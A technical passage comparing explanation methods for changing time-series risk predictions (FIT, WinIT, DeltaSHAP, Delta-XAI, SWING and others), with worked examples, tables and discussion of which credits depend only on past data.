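The four values average 0.4, as they should if the earlier forecast was ideal. If both results are abnormal, the risk rises by 0.4. To divide this rise, we could keep one result and treat the other as unknown. With A alone, the risk averages 0.65, a rise of 0.25. With B alone it averages 0.5, a rise of 0.10. Or we could start from 0.8 and remove one result. The risk then falls by 0.30 without A and by 0.15 without B. Keeping one result at a time accounts for 0.35 of the rise and removing one at a time for 0.45, because two abnormal results raise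 the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. (The average of the two answers is the Shapley division, 0.275 and 0.125, which does add up to 0.4.)

Keeping part of an input and removing it also test different things. In *Beyond Sufficiency*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) call part of an input sufficient if it preserves the prediction on its own, and necessary if the prediction changes without it. In their example, a model detects heart attacks from an ECG, mainly by a raised stretch of the curve in some leads, while other leads often show a matching dip. Either pattern alone could preserve the diagnosis, but only masking the raised stretch would reverse it.

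### The shift that one measurement explains

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced FIT (Feature Importance in Time), which keeps one measurement from the newest step, or a chosen group, and removes the others. It applies to models that output a probability for each class, such as death and survival, after every step. To compare two sets of class probabilities, P and Q, it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

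KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(k) · log₂(P(k) / Q(k)),

where the sum runs over the classes k. The divergence is zero if P and Q are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes it. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit.

Let pₜ be the prediction after step t and pₜ₋₁ the prediction one step earlier. Let q be the prediction from everything up to step t − 1 together with only the chosen measurements S from step t. The score of S is

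I(S, t) = KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) − KL(pₜ ‖ q).

The first term measures the whole shift in the prediction, and the second measures the part that S does not explain. If S alone would have produced the new prediction, the second term is zero and S gets credit for the entire shift.

The model can't compute q directly because it needs a value for every measurement. FIT therefore uses a second model, a generator, to supply the missing ones:

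1. Train the generator on existing records to output a probability distribution for all the measurements at the next step, given the steps so far. This needs no outcome labels.
2. At step t, run the original model on the record up to t − 1 and on the record up to t, and compute the whole shift.
3. Take the generator's distribution for step t and condition it on the actual values of S.
4. Draw several sets of values for the other measurements from this distribution, run the original model with each set, and average the predictions to get q.
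5. Compute the unexplained shift and subtract it from the whole shift.

The generator is a recurrent network that outputs a Gaussian distribution with correlations between the measurements. If S is a very low systolic blood pressure, for example, the generator will tend to draw low diastolic pressures too.

When tests A and B are both abnormal, pₜ is (0.8, 0.2) for death and survival, and pₜ₋₁ is (0.4, 0.6). The whole shift is

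0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.6) = 0.80 − 0.32 = 0.48 bits.

With A alone, q is (0.65, 0.35), so the unexplained shift is

0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.35) = 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08 bits,

and A scores 0.40. With B alone, q is (0.5, 0.5), the unexplained shift is 0.28 bits, and B scores 0.20. The two scores add up to about 0.6 bits, more than the whole shift, so FIT is not complete.

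### What the sign means

The same calculation for the other three combinations of results gives some surprising scores.

| A, B | New risk (was 0.4) | Risk from A alone | Risk from B alone | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, abnormal | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Abnormal, normal | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Normal, abnormal | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
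| Normal, normal | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

In the second row, both scores are negative even though the risk rises. A alone would have raised the risk to 0.65 and B alone would have lowered it to 0.30, and both values are further from the new risk of 0.5 than the old risk was. A negative score means that the measurement alone would have made the prediction a worse approximation of the new one, not that it lowered the risk. A positive score doesn't mean that the measurement raised the risk either, since two normal results get positive scores for bringing it down to 0.1.

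The KL divergence measures only how far apart two predictions are, so it doesn't show whether the risk rose or fell. In *DeltaSHAP*, Kim and colleagues object that clinicians most need to know whether a measurement points to deterioration or recovery. FIT already computes the numbers needed for this, but its score discards them. In the example, q shows that an abnormal A alone would have raised the risk by 0.25.

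KL also gives more weight to changes that start from a small probability. A rise in risk from 0.01 to 0.11 scores 0.24 bits, while a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 scores only 0.03 bits.

### Why the score is past-only

The FIT score for step t uses only data up to step t, so it is final as soon as that step's measurements arrive. This assumes that the generator has already been trained on other patients' records. Otherwise, it could have learned from this patient's later values. Tonekaboni and colleagues also suggest normalising the scores to make them easier to read, but dividing by a total over the whole sequence would let later steps change earlier scores, as happens in Temporal Integrated Gradients.

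In the three-coin example, each step has only one measurement, so its score is the whole shift at that step. If we treat the possible values of y as classes, an ideal predictor gives the tosses 0.21, 1 and 1 bits for both (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). In both sequences, the last toss settles which of two equally likely outcomes occurs, so it gets one bit whether it raises or lowers the expected outcome. Averaged over all eight sequences, the steps get 0.31, 1 and 0.5 bits. These add up to 1.81 bits, the initial uncertainty about y, much as the mean squared prediction differences add up to the variance of y.

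### Joint and unused measurements

Keeping only one measurement at a time can miss the effect of a combination. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that heart rate and blood pressure may signal instability when they stop moving together, even if neither change would be alarming alone. If the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two measurements is abnormal, as with the earlier pair of coins, each measurement scores zero alone, but the pair scores a full bit. FIT can score groups this way, so a hospital could score a standard panel of blood tests as one unit. The user has to choose the group because 28 measurements have over 268 million subsets.

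FIT can also credit a measurement that the model does not use. Suppose the two blood tests from earlier, which agree nine times out of ten, now arrive in the same step. The model uses only the second test and outputs 1 if it is abnormal. If both are abnormal and the forecast was 0.5, the used test scores 1 bit. But if we keep only the unused test, the generator fills in an abnormal result for the other one nine times out of ten, so q is 0.9 and the unused test scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits.

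*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that an input should get no credit if it adds no information about the model's output once the other inputs are known, and counts FIT among the methods closest to meeting this condition. However, it describes FIT as removing the measurement being scored. As originally defined, FIT removes the other measurements, and it fails the condition in the blood test example. Removing the unused test instead would change nothing, so the test would get no credit.

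An irrelevant measurement can also get a nonzero score if the original model and the generator are inconsistent with each other. The old prediction comes from the original model, whereas q is an average over the generator's samples. With an ideal predictor and generator, the old prediction and q would be equal for an irrelevant measurement. If the original model's predictions drift upwards from step to step for no reason, every measurement's score includes part of that drift.

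### Signals that act after a delay

Suppose a measurement arrives and the prediction doesn't change until two steps later. When the measurement arrives, the whole shift is zero, so its score is −KL(pₜ ‖ q), which can't be positive. When the prediction changes, FIT scores only the measurements that arrive at that step.

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, using a label that switches from 0 to 1 two steps after a spike. FIT ranked the spike about 168th on average among 240 observations.

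The delay depends on what the model predicts. In this test, the model predicts the current label, which is still 0 when the spike arrives. If it instead predicted the final label perfectly from each prefix, its prediction would change as soon as the spike arrived, because the spike already determines the outcome. But many real scores also predict a target that changes over time. In one common hospital benchmark, the task is to predict whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. A test result that makes death likely in three days should leave today's forecast unchanged, so FIT would give that result no credit.

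Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that FIT covers only immediate effects. They say an extension would have to measure shifts over longer intervals and use a generator that can fill in several steps.

### Removing a feature over a stretch of time

Leung and colleagues' method, WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), removes the feature being scored and keeps the others. Removing one reading usually isn't enough, because the next reading of the same feature contains much of the same information. WinIT therefore removes every reading of the feature from time a to a later time b and measures how much the prediction at b changes. This change, written i(a, b), is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities with and without those readings.

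This change reflects the whole stretch. To isolate the reading at a, WinIT subtracts the effect of removing everything after it:

credit of the reading at a for the prediction at b = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b).

If b = a, there is nothing to subtract, so the credit is i(a, a). The reading's final score is its average credit for the predictions at times a, a + 1, …, a + N − 1, where the user chooses the window size N.

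For example, suppose a spike at step 2 makes the predicted risk jump from 0 to 1 at step 4, and the generator rarely produces spikes. With N = 3, the spike's credits are as follows.

| Prediction at step b | Change if steps 2 to b are missing | Change if steps 3 to b are missing | Credit of the spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none missing | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The change is 2 because both class probabilities change by 1. The spike's average is 0.67. The readings at steps 1 and 3 get zero because including them in the missing stretch changes nothing further. With N = 2, the window would end too early and the spike would also get zero. Leung and colleagues saw the same threshold in their test, where results improved substantially up to N = 3 and then levelled off.

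When we sum one feature's credits for a prediction over the window, the subtraction cancels everything except the effect of removing all of that feature's readings in the window. But the totals for different features need not add up to the change in the prediction, so WinIT isn't complete either.

WinIT's scores can be negative too, and the sign again doesn't show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. Suppose a model adds up a feature's readings, and +1 is followed by −1. Removing both readings keeps the total at 0, while removing only the second changes it to 1. Because the second reading cancelled the first, the first gets a negative score.

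### The price of waiting

The spike's WinIT score is 0 when it arrives and one step later, then rises to 0.67 at step 4. If another patient has the same record up to step 2 but receives treatment at step 3 that keeps the risk at 0, the spike's score stays at 0. WinIT isn't past-only, because the spike's score depends on what happens after it.

The coin example shows the same thing. Because the outcome is a number, we can replace the difference in class probabilities with the absolute difference between forecasts. With ideal forecasts and a correct generator, removing a stretch of tosses returns the forecast to its value before the stretch. For (1, 1, 0), the forecasts are 1, 1.5, 2 and 1. The first toss scores 0.5 for the forecast right after it, |2 − 1| − |2 − 1.5| = 0.5 for the next and |1 − 1| − |1 − 1.5| = −0.5 for the last, which average to 0.17.

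| Method | Credits for (1, 1, 1) | Credits for (1, 1, 0) | Past-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differences | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | Yes |
| FIT, in bits | 0.21, 1, 1 | 0.21, 1, 1 | Yes |
| WinIT, N = 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.17, 0, 1 | No |

The loss is limited in two ways. First, a reading's score stops changing after N − 1 further steps, so with hourly data and N = 10, each score is final nine hours after the reading. Second, a reading's credit for a particular prediction uses no data from after that prediction, so a monitoring system could store each credit permanently as it arises and revise only the reading's average.

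### What to put in place of a missing value

Every removal method must replace the values it removes, and the choice of replacement can determine the result. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.1 for each degree of temperature above 37°C, with a minimum of 0. A patient has a temperature of 39.5°C for the second hour in a row, even though a drug should have started to lower it. The model predicts a risk of 0.25, and the credit given to the newest reading depends on what replaces it.

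| Replacement | Value | Risk | Credit of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0°C | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average patient | 37°C | 0 | 0.25 |
| Last value | 39.5°C | 0.25 | 0 |
| Generator (average of samples) | 38.5°C | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Replacing the removed reading with the average compares the patient with a typical one. Replacing it with the last value compares the present with the previous hour, so a fever that persists gets no credit. Replacing it with a value from the generator compares the reading with the one expected from the record so far, so a fever that persists gets credit if it was expected to fall.

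Zero gives the same credit as the average here only because this model's risk can't go below 0. A neural network that has never seen a temperature of 0°C could output anything. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues used a generative model's error to measure how unrealistic hospital records become when values are replaced. The score was 0.840 for zeros, 0.222 for averages and 0.093 for carrying the last value forward. Zeros changed the predictions about twice as much as last values did, so some of the apparent importance was probably a reaction to unrealistic inputs.

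*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods* isolates this effect with two models of data in which the second reading is always a fixed multiple of the first. One model uses only the second reading. The other adds a term that is nonzero only when the readings depart from that multiple, so the two models agree on every possible record. A common approximation to Shapley values gives the first reading 0 under the model without the extra term and 0.20 under the model with it, because the approximation's baseline values break the link between the readings and activate that term.

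Random replacements can have the same problem. An older method, Feature Occlusion, draws them from a uniform distribution. Tonekaboni and colleagues also tried drawing from all the values of the feature in the data, but if the feature rises over time, this can put an early value late in the record. Carrying the last value forward avoids such jumps, but it can create impossible combinations, such as an old diastolic pressure that is higher than the new systolic pressure.

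Generators can also produce these combinations. WinIT's generator is conditioned only on the record before time a, while the other features keep their actual values from a to b. If all of a patient's blood pressures collapse after a and WinIT removes one of them, the generator will probably fill in normal values beside the collapsed ones. FIT avoids this by conditioning its generator on the measurement it keeps, but the generator then has to fill in all the others. Both generators also have to fill in values for patients with rare conditions, for which there are the fewest training examples and an explanation may matter most.

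Generators also take time to run. Kim and colleagues measured 1.90 seconds per explanation for FIT and 0.68 for WinIT, compared with 0.08 for integrated gradients. They also could not run WinIT on changes over 24 steps because of limits on the generator.

### Removal methods since 2025

*DeltaSHAP* (2025) also uses only past inputs, but it doesn't need a generator. It divides credit among the newest measurements by trying them in different combinations and filling in the omitted ones the way the monitored model already fills in missing values, for example with the last values. Measurements not taken at that step get no credit. Like FIT, it can't credit a reading for an effect that appears later.

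*Delta-XAI* (2025) adapts FIT, WinIT and other methods, and spreads the credit for each change in the prediction over the whole window of recent readings. It computes these credits using only the readings received so far.

Mask methods search for a small set of input values that preserves the prediction when the rest are replaced. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) adapts two of them, Dynamask and ExtremalMask, to forecasting. Dynamask normally replaces masked values with a moving average of the same feature, while ExtremalMask learns the replacements together with the mask. Both optimise the mask for all time steps at once, so later values can affect whether an early value is selected.

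TimePNS, the method in *Beyond Sufficiency*, makes the most use of later data. It encodes the complete series as a set of hidden factors, sets one factor at one time to a reference value, and works out how the later factors would have changed. It then decodes the altered series and records any drop in the probability of the predicted class. Unlike WinIT, which would remove a fever but leave the fast heart rate it caused, TimePNS can lower the heart rate too. The calculation relies on a learned causal model and a linear approximation. Ma and colleagues use the results to refine a mask that also depends on the complete series, so the credits are retrospective.

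| Method | Credit for step t uses data up to | Can credit a delayed effect? |
|---|---|---|
| FIT, DeltaSHAP | Step t | No |
| WinIT | Step t + N − 1 | Yes, within the window |
| Delta-XAI | The later of the two predictions | Yes, but the credit can change |
| Mask methods | The end of the input | Yes |
| TimePNS | The end of the series | Yes |

*TimeSAE* (2026) leaves FIT out of its comparisons because it rates WinIT as stronger in both results and concept. Choosing WinIT over FIT is reasonable for finished records, but a live display would lose FIT's credits, which are final as soon as an observation arrives.

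Changing the model's target can sometimes remove the need to choose. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend predicting several steps ahead for long-term conditions. Suppose a spike leads to an alarm two steps later unless a doctor treats the patient, and doctors treat 30% of cases. A model that predicts the alarm two or more steps ahead would raise its forecast to 0.7 when the spike arrives, and FIT could credit the spike immediately. If treatment follows, the treatment gets the credit for the fall in risk and the spike keeps its score. WinIT, applied to a model of the current alarm, would give the spike no credit in treated patients. A past-only score can therefore include a delayed effect as far as the model can forecast it, but it credits the expected effect regardless of what happens afterwards.

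## Explaining why a monitored risk score has changed

In their conference slides on *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues note that a sepsis risk of 75% needs a different explanation if it rose from 50% than if it fell from 90%. They also describe a patient whose risk rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. An explanation of the 70% alone would often still highlight the readings behind the earlier rise, but the clinician now needs to know what caused the recovery.

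The same problem arises when monitoring machines. In *Why did the prediction change?*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Wang (2024) studied deployed models that predict failures of turbine brake pads. Wang built an interface that explains a new prediction by showing what has changed in the input values, the prediction and each input's contribution.

All the methods below explain a difference between two predictions. They vary in which predictions they compare and whether they can attribute part of the difference to older readings.

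### The change since the doctor's last visit

Hardt and colleagues explain the rise in risk between the doctor's last visit, at time t₀, and the present, t₁. Their simplest method is the prediction difference pₜ − pₜ₋₁, which they call a time derivative. Their LSTM reads one test result per step, even when several arrive together, so each difference corresponds to a single result.

Later inputs don't change these credits, and the credits over any period add up to the change in the risk score. A doctor who last came at 8 o'clock and a nurse who last came at 10 can therefore use the same stored list, each adding up the credits since their last visit. The drawback is that results from the same blood sample must enter the model in some order, and that order determines how redundant results share the credit.

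Differences between neighbouring predictions are also noisy. Hardt and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss,

η · Σ (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)², with η = 0.005.

In the patient record shown, the penalty removes much of the noise and keeps the shape of the risk curve, although the predicted risk is lower throughout. However, a jump of 0.4 in one step adds 0.16η to the loss, while four rises of 0.1 add only 0.04η in total. Training therefore slightly favors a gradual response to an important result, which would pass some of that result's credit to whatever arrives next.

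### What a linear system shows

To compare the methods, Hardt and colleagues analyse a system whose memory h and risk p follow

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ and pₜ = ½‖hₜ‖²,

where A and B are fixed matrices. The gradient of the risk at time t₁ with respect to the input at time t is

h(t₁)ᵀ · A^(t₁−t) · B.

The gradient depends on an input's age only through the power to which A is raised. If A is the single number 0.8, the gradient for an input ten steps old is 11% of that for the newest. If A is 1.2, it is six times as large. Plain gradients can therefore favour very recent or very old inputs only because of their age. Hardt and colleagues limit this effect by considering only inputs that arrived after t₀.

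The same system reveals a weakness of prediction differences. Suppose A is 0.9, the memory is at 2 and the next input is 0. The memory fades to 1.8 and the risk falls from 2 to 1.62. The new input gets a credit of −0.38, although the risk would have fallen by the same amount with no new information at all. A prediction difference always includes this drift. (An ideal forecast has no such drift, but a trained model may.)

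### Comparing with the last known values

Hardt and colleagues' other main method is integrated gradients with the baseline described earlier, which repeats the values last known at t₀. They call it temporal integrated gradients, a name Enguehard later gave to a different method. Suppose a patient's temperature was 98°F at the last visit and is now 102°F. The plain gradient at 102 may be close to zero, but integrated gradients accumulates gradients along the path from 98 to 102. It therefore attributes risk to temperature because the path crosses the fever threshold of 100.4, where the risk responds strongly.

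The baseline is a frozen record that keeps the original pattern of measurements and replaces only their results. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so the presence of a test in the record can raise the predicted risk, whatever its result. Because the actual and frozen records contain the same tests, the credits cover only the effect of the results. The credits add up to the current risk minus the risk on the frozen record, and this total need not equal the rise in risk since t₀.

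In the linear system, the average gradient along the path is the mean of the gradients at its two ends. Both gradients depend on the memory at t₁, so the credit assigned to a reading can change when the next one arrives. The method uses only the inputs up to the current time step.

### How clinicians rated the explanations

To test the methods, Hardt and colleagues used records of more than 50,000 hospital stays, in which about 8% of patients died. They assumed a doctor had finished rounds 12 hours after admission. A separate model then recomputed the risk of death every two hours until hour 24, and raised an alert if the risk had grown by at least half and reached 0.2. They sampled only first alerts with at least 40 new events, since a doctor could read a shorter list unaided.

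Explanations could include only vital signs and laboratory results, because including drugs can be misleading. For example, doctors give norepinephrine to patients in shock, so the drug is associated with a high risk of death even though it lowers that risk.

One intensive-care doctor and two medical students rated more than 800 results from 40 alerts between them. They could read each patient's chart up to hour 12 and then judged how likely each new result was to indicate that the patient had got worse. Every method supplied its top three results, which the raters saw in random order. A result counted as correct if its rating was "very likely" or "extremely likely".

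A second test used acute kidney injury, where the right explanation is known. Under the definition used, a patient has the condition if blood creatinine has risen enough or urine output has stayed low enough. An explanation was correct if it ranked a recent value of either measurement highest. The table gives the share of correct explanations in both tests.

| Method | Risk of death, top 3 | Kidney injury, top 1 |
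|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Gradients | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Attention weights | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Smoothed prediction differences | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Odds ratio | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients from last known values | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Integrated gradients ranked first both in the ratings and on kidney injury. In the ratings, their 95% interval was 0.47 to 0.68, compared with 0.30 to 0.50 for prediction differences. On kidney injury, the gap is small given the sample of 100 cases.

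These ratings are hard to interpret because the odds ratio scored almost as high as the best method without using the neural network. It compares the odds of death when a result lies in a given range with the odds when it lies outside, using only counts from past patients. The raters judged whether a result is a sign of deterioration, and a method can do well at that without showing what the model used. The alerts also came from a different model than the explanations, as Hardt and colleagues acknowledge. A low score for prediction differences could mean that they describe the model badly, or that they correctly describe a model that relies on different evidence than doctors do.

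One case shows the effect of the choice of baseline. The risk for a patient with presumed sepsis rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. A version of the odds ratio adjusted for earlier values picked a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%, all of which had been abnormal or unchanged before the visit. Integrated gradients picked low urine output and two blood pressures, 55 and 74 mmHg. Neither pressure would be an emergency in itself, but they had fallen from 72 and 95. The raters found these three observations convincing.

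### DeltaSHAP

In *DeltaSHAP*, Kim and colleagues divide credit only among the newest measurements. Their model reads a sliding window of the last W steps. If f is the model's risk, the quantity to explain at step T is

Δ = f(window ending at T) − f(the same window without the measurements of step T).

For an LSTM, the missing measurements take their last known values, and the method estimates Shapley values from a sample of random orders.

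In the previous section's example of two blood tests, the risk was 0.1 with both normal, 0.5 with only A abnormal, 0.2 with only B abnormal and 0.8 with both abnormal. If both were normal last time and both are abnormal now, carrying the old values forward gives 0.1, so Δ is 0.7. If A enters first, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.3. If B enters first, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.1. The averages are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B.

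Finally, Kim and colleagues rescale the credits so that they add up to Δ. In exact arithmetic this has no effect, because the changes within each order already add up to Δ. The credits use no data from after step T, so DeltaSHAP is past-only, provided that the system stores the credits and doesn't recompute them later with new random orders.

Although Kim and colleagues describe Δ as the change between consecutive predictions, it is only part of that change:

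f(window T) − f(window T−1) = Δ + [f(window T without its new measurements) − f(window T−1)].

The term in brackets is the change in the score when time passes, the oldest step leaves the window and no new measurement arrives. DeltaSHAP doesn't attribute this change to any measurement. This keeps drift from being attributed to a new reading, but it also means the score can move noticeably while the displayed attributions stay near zero.

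DeltaSHAP takes about 0.02 seconds per explanation. In a task that predicts death within 24 hours, removing the quarter of the newest measurements that DeltaSHAP ranked highest changed the predictions 62% more than removing the quarter ranked highest by the best of eight other methods. The comparison favours DeltaSHAP because the test, like DeltaSHAP, removes measurements by carrying old values forward.

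### Two windows with different contents

The leftover term exists because two consecutive scores are computed from windows with different inputs. The later window drops one step, adds a new one, and moves every other step back one position. Even for a simple average, there is no single natural way to divide the resulting change.

In *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates*, Khani and Assent (2026) study averages and similar statistics over live data, such as the response times of a cloud service. A window containing their example values 2, 4 and 10 has an average of 5.33. When the 2 drops out and a 16 arrives, the average rises by 4.67 to 10.

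One method splits the average of the three readings by assigning each reading a third of its value. Another computes each reading's Shapley value in both windows and takes the difference between the two. In the Shapley calculation, the value of a set of readings is its average, and the value of the empty set is 0.

| Part of the change | Thirds | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 16 arrives | +5.33 | +7.83 |
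| 4 and 10 stay | 0 | −3.89 |
| 2 leaves | −0.67 | +0.72 |

Both columns add up to the full change, apart from rounding, but the last row has opposite signs in the two columns. In the first, the 2 had made a positive contribution, which is lost when it leaves. In the second, the Shapley column, the 2 had been holding the average down, so removing it raises the average. The Shapley column also gives less credit to two readings that didn't change, because they are no longer high next to a 16. The three rows correspond to the three parts of the *Delta-XAI* identity given earlier.

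Khani and Assent show that the Shapley values for counts, sums, averages and variances can be computed from a few running totals, which take about two microseconds to update when the window moves. No fixed number of totals is enough for a maximum or a minimum. Their method explains the statistic's current value and revises the credits it assigned earlier as the window moves, so it is prefix-restricted.

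For a neural network, there is no formula to suggest a preferred way to divide up the change in score. A recurrent model that reads the whole record, such as Hardt and colleagues' model, never drops old observations from its input, but its memory of them can fade, which has much the same effect.

### Turning any method into an explanation of change

In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues reduce the explanation of a change to the explanation of a single output. For two times T₁ < T₂, they define a new function of all the readings in either window,

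g(readings from T₁ − W + 1 to T₂) = f(window ending at T₂) − f(window ending at T₁),

and apply an existing method to g as if it were the model. They call g a wrapper. It needs no retraining of f, and the two windows must overlap.

Ten of the 14 methods Kim and colleagues adapted work on g directly, including integrated gradients, WinIT and two mask methods. The other four need small changes. For example, FIT has to run on f because it works with class probabilities, and g is a difference between predictions. Explaining g gives the same result as explaining the two predictions separately and subtracting only if the method is linear. When Kim and colleagues subtracted the masks that Dynamask had learned for two neighbouring steps, removing the top 50 readings hardly affected the change in prediction.

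By default, the wrapper explains the class whose probability rose most. If a patient is recovering, that class is survival, so a positive credit means that the reading raised the predicted chance of survival. Anyone who adds up credits over several hours needs to choose one class and use it throughout, because otherwise readings that raise the risk score and readings that lower it can both count as positive.

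The function g takes no input from after T₂, so a method that uses only g's inputs is prefix-restricted. Its attributions are not past-only, however, because the method can give older readings in the windows new credit at every step.

### A path through recent windows

Kim and colleagues propose SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients), a variant of integrated gradients. Its path runs through windows of data actually observed from the patient, to avoid the unrealistic records on the path from a baseline of zeros.

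Let C(a → b) be the integrated-gradients credits along a path from the window ending at step a to the window ending at step b. The path visits every window in between and moves in a straight line from each to the next. The credits for the change from T₁ to T₂ are

½ [C(T₁−1 → T₂) + C(T₂−1 → T₂)] − ½ [C(T₁−1 → T₁) + C(T₂−1 → T₁)].

Each prediction thus has two baselines, the windows just before T₁ and just before T₂. Both brackets use the same baselines, so the model's outputs on them cancel when we add up the credits. The total is f at T₂ minus f at T₁, so the credits satisfy completeness for the change.

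Kim and colleagues prove two further properties. Implementation invariance means that two networks that compute the same function get the same credits. Skew-symmetry means that swapping T₁ and T₂ within one record reverses the sign of every credit, which follows directly from the formula. A patient who recovers by passing back through the same values produces a different record with different baselines, so the credits for the recovery need not mirror those for the decline.

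Suppose the window holds two readings and the score is their product. The readings at steps 1 to 4 are 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the windows ending at steps 2, 3 and 4 are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 4), with scores of 1, 2 and 8. We want to explain the rise of 6 from step 3 to step 4.

For a product, a straight path credits each position with its own change times the average of the other position.

- From (1, 1) to (1, 2), the credits are 0 and 1.
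- From (1, 2) to (2, 4), they are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 1.5 = 3.

The two paths to the window at step 4 therefore give (3, 4) and (3, 3), with a mean of (3, 3.5). The two paths to the window at step 3 give (0, 1) and, since that window is its own baseline, (0, 0), with a mean of (0, 0.5). Before subtracting, we have to match the readings by time because, as Rajkumar and colleagues point out in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, subtracting position by position would mix readings from different times. The first mean covers steps 3 and 4 and the second covers steps 2 and 3, so step 3 gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

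| Method | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Past-only |
| DeltaSHAP | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Past-only |
| Integrated gradients on g, zero baseline | −1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | Prefix-restricted |
| SWING | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | Prefix-restricted |

DeltaSHAP carries the 2 forward, for a score of 2 × 2 = 4, and credits the new reading with the remaining 4 points. The other 2 points of the rise come from the old reading of 2 replacing a 1 in the first position. The prediction difference also credits these points to step 4, while the last two methods give step 3 a share.

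If the fourth reading had been 1 instead of 4, SWING would have given step 3 a credit of 1.0 instead of 2.5. Step 3 had also received credit when its own reading arrived. The explanation of the change from step 3 to step 4 never needs revising, so a hospital could store the credits for each change permanently. But a reading's total credit keeps changing until the reading leaves the windows.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, SWING took 0.35 seconds per explanation, about four times as long as ordinary integrated gradients. It scored best in most of their faithfulness comparisons.

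### Heatmaps that depend on later observations

In Yadav and Subbian's study of circulatory-failure forecasts, some heatmaps depended on later observations. The full set of explanations is also unwieldy. A week in intensive care has 2,016 five-minute steps with 231 features each, so a method that scores how much each reading contributed to each prediction produces about 940 million numbers for one patient and one outcome. About half of these should be zero because the reading came after the prediction. Yadav and Subbian know of no clear way to combine the heatmaps. Averaging them could hide when a reading mattered.

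They don't trace how later observations got into the maps for occlusion, ablation and permutation. One possible route is a replacement value drawn from later in the record. Cutting the record at time T before running the explanation method is a simple safeguard, whatever the route. The Delta-XAI wrapper makes this cut automatically.

Yadav and Subbian also criticize FIT and Enguehard's Temporal Integrated Gradients for giving credits that changed abruptly from one step to the next, unlike the gradual trends in most intensive-care data. RETAIN, a network with built-in attention weights, gave smoother credits, but they became large mainly after the failure had begun. Yadav and Subbian prefer the mask methods Dynamask and ExtremalMask, whose credits were smooth and rose before the onset.

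This recommendation is hard to reconcile with their concern about later data. Both methods fit one mask to all time steps at once, including the onset, so a rise in credit before the onset doesn't show that they would have given a warning. Yadav and Subbian rely on the model's causal design to exclude later data, but that design excludes it only from the predictions. The smoothness is also weak evidence, at least for Dynamask, which rewards smooth masks during fitting. Abrupt credits can also be correct. If one laboratory result raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.6, a past-only record should show a spike at that result and little on either side.

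Yadav and Subbian judged the maps by eye. They present the methods as tools for model developers and leave bedside use to future work.

### When to recompute an explanation

Data-centre sensors can deliver a new score every few seconds, and a full SWING explanation of each one is expensive. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* keeps SWING and adds a rule for deciding when to run it. Rajkumar and colleagues track a running average μ of the score s and a running average d of its distance from μ:

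μₜ = (1 − α)·μₜ₋₁ + α·sₜ

dₜ = (1 − α)·dₜ₋₁ + α·|sₜ − μₜ₋₁|.

For temperature sensors, α is 0.05. The system computes a new explanation if any of these conditions holds:

- No explanation exists yet.
- The new score is more than 2.5·dₜ₋₁ away from μₜ₋₁.
- The inputs have changed by an unusual amount since the last step.
- The stored explanation is 60 steps old, which is ten minutes at one reading every ten seconds.

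For example, if μ is 0.20 and d is 0.02, a score of 0.24 keeps the old explanation on screen and a score of 0.30 triggers a new one. The rule uses only past and present data. Between refreshes, the screen shows the last explanation, labelled as stored context and fading by 3% per step. Its credits add up to an earlier change in the score and do not explain the current one.

On a simulated 48-hour stream, the system recomputed 8.1% of explanations for temperature and 4.6% for power. In a shorter timing test with 17 refreshes in 101 steps, the average time per step fell from 62.6 to 9.75 milliseconds.

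The refreshes also came at useful times. Rajkumar and colleagues counted how many anomalies had at least one new explanation while they lasted, and compared their rule with schedules that had the same number of refreshes. These tests used a simpler version of the rule that uses only the score.

| Schedule | Three servers | Larger server dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100% | 75.0% |
| Regular intervals | 82.8% | 52.8% |
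| Random | 86.1% | 40.3% |

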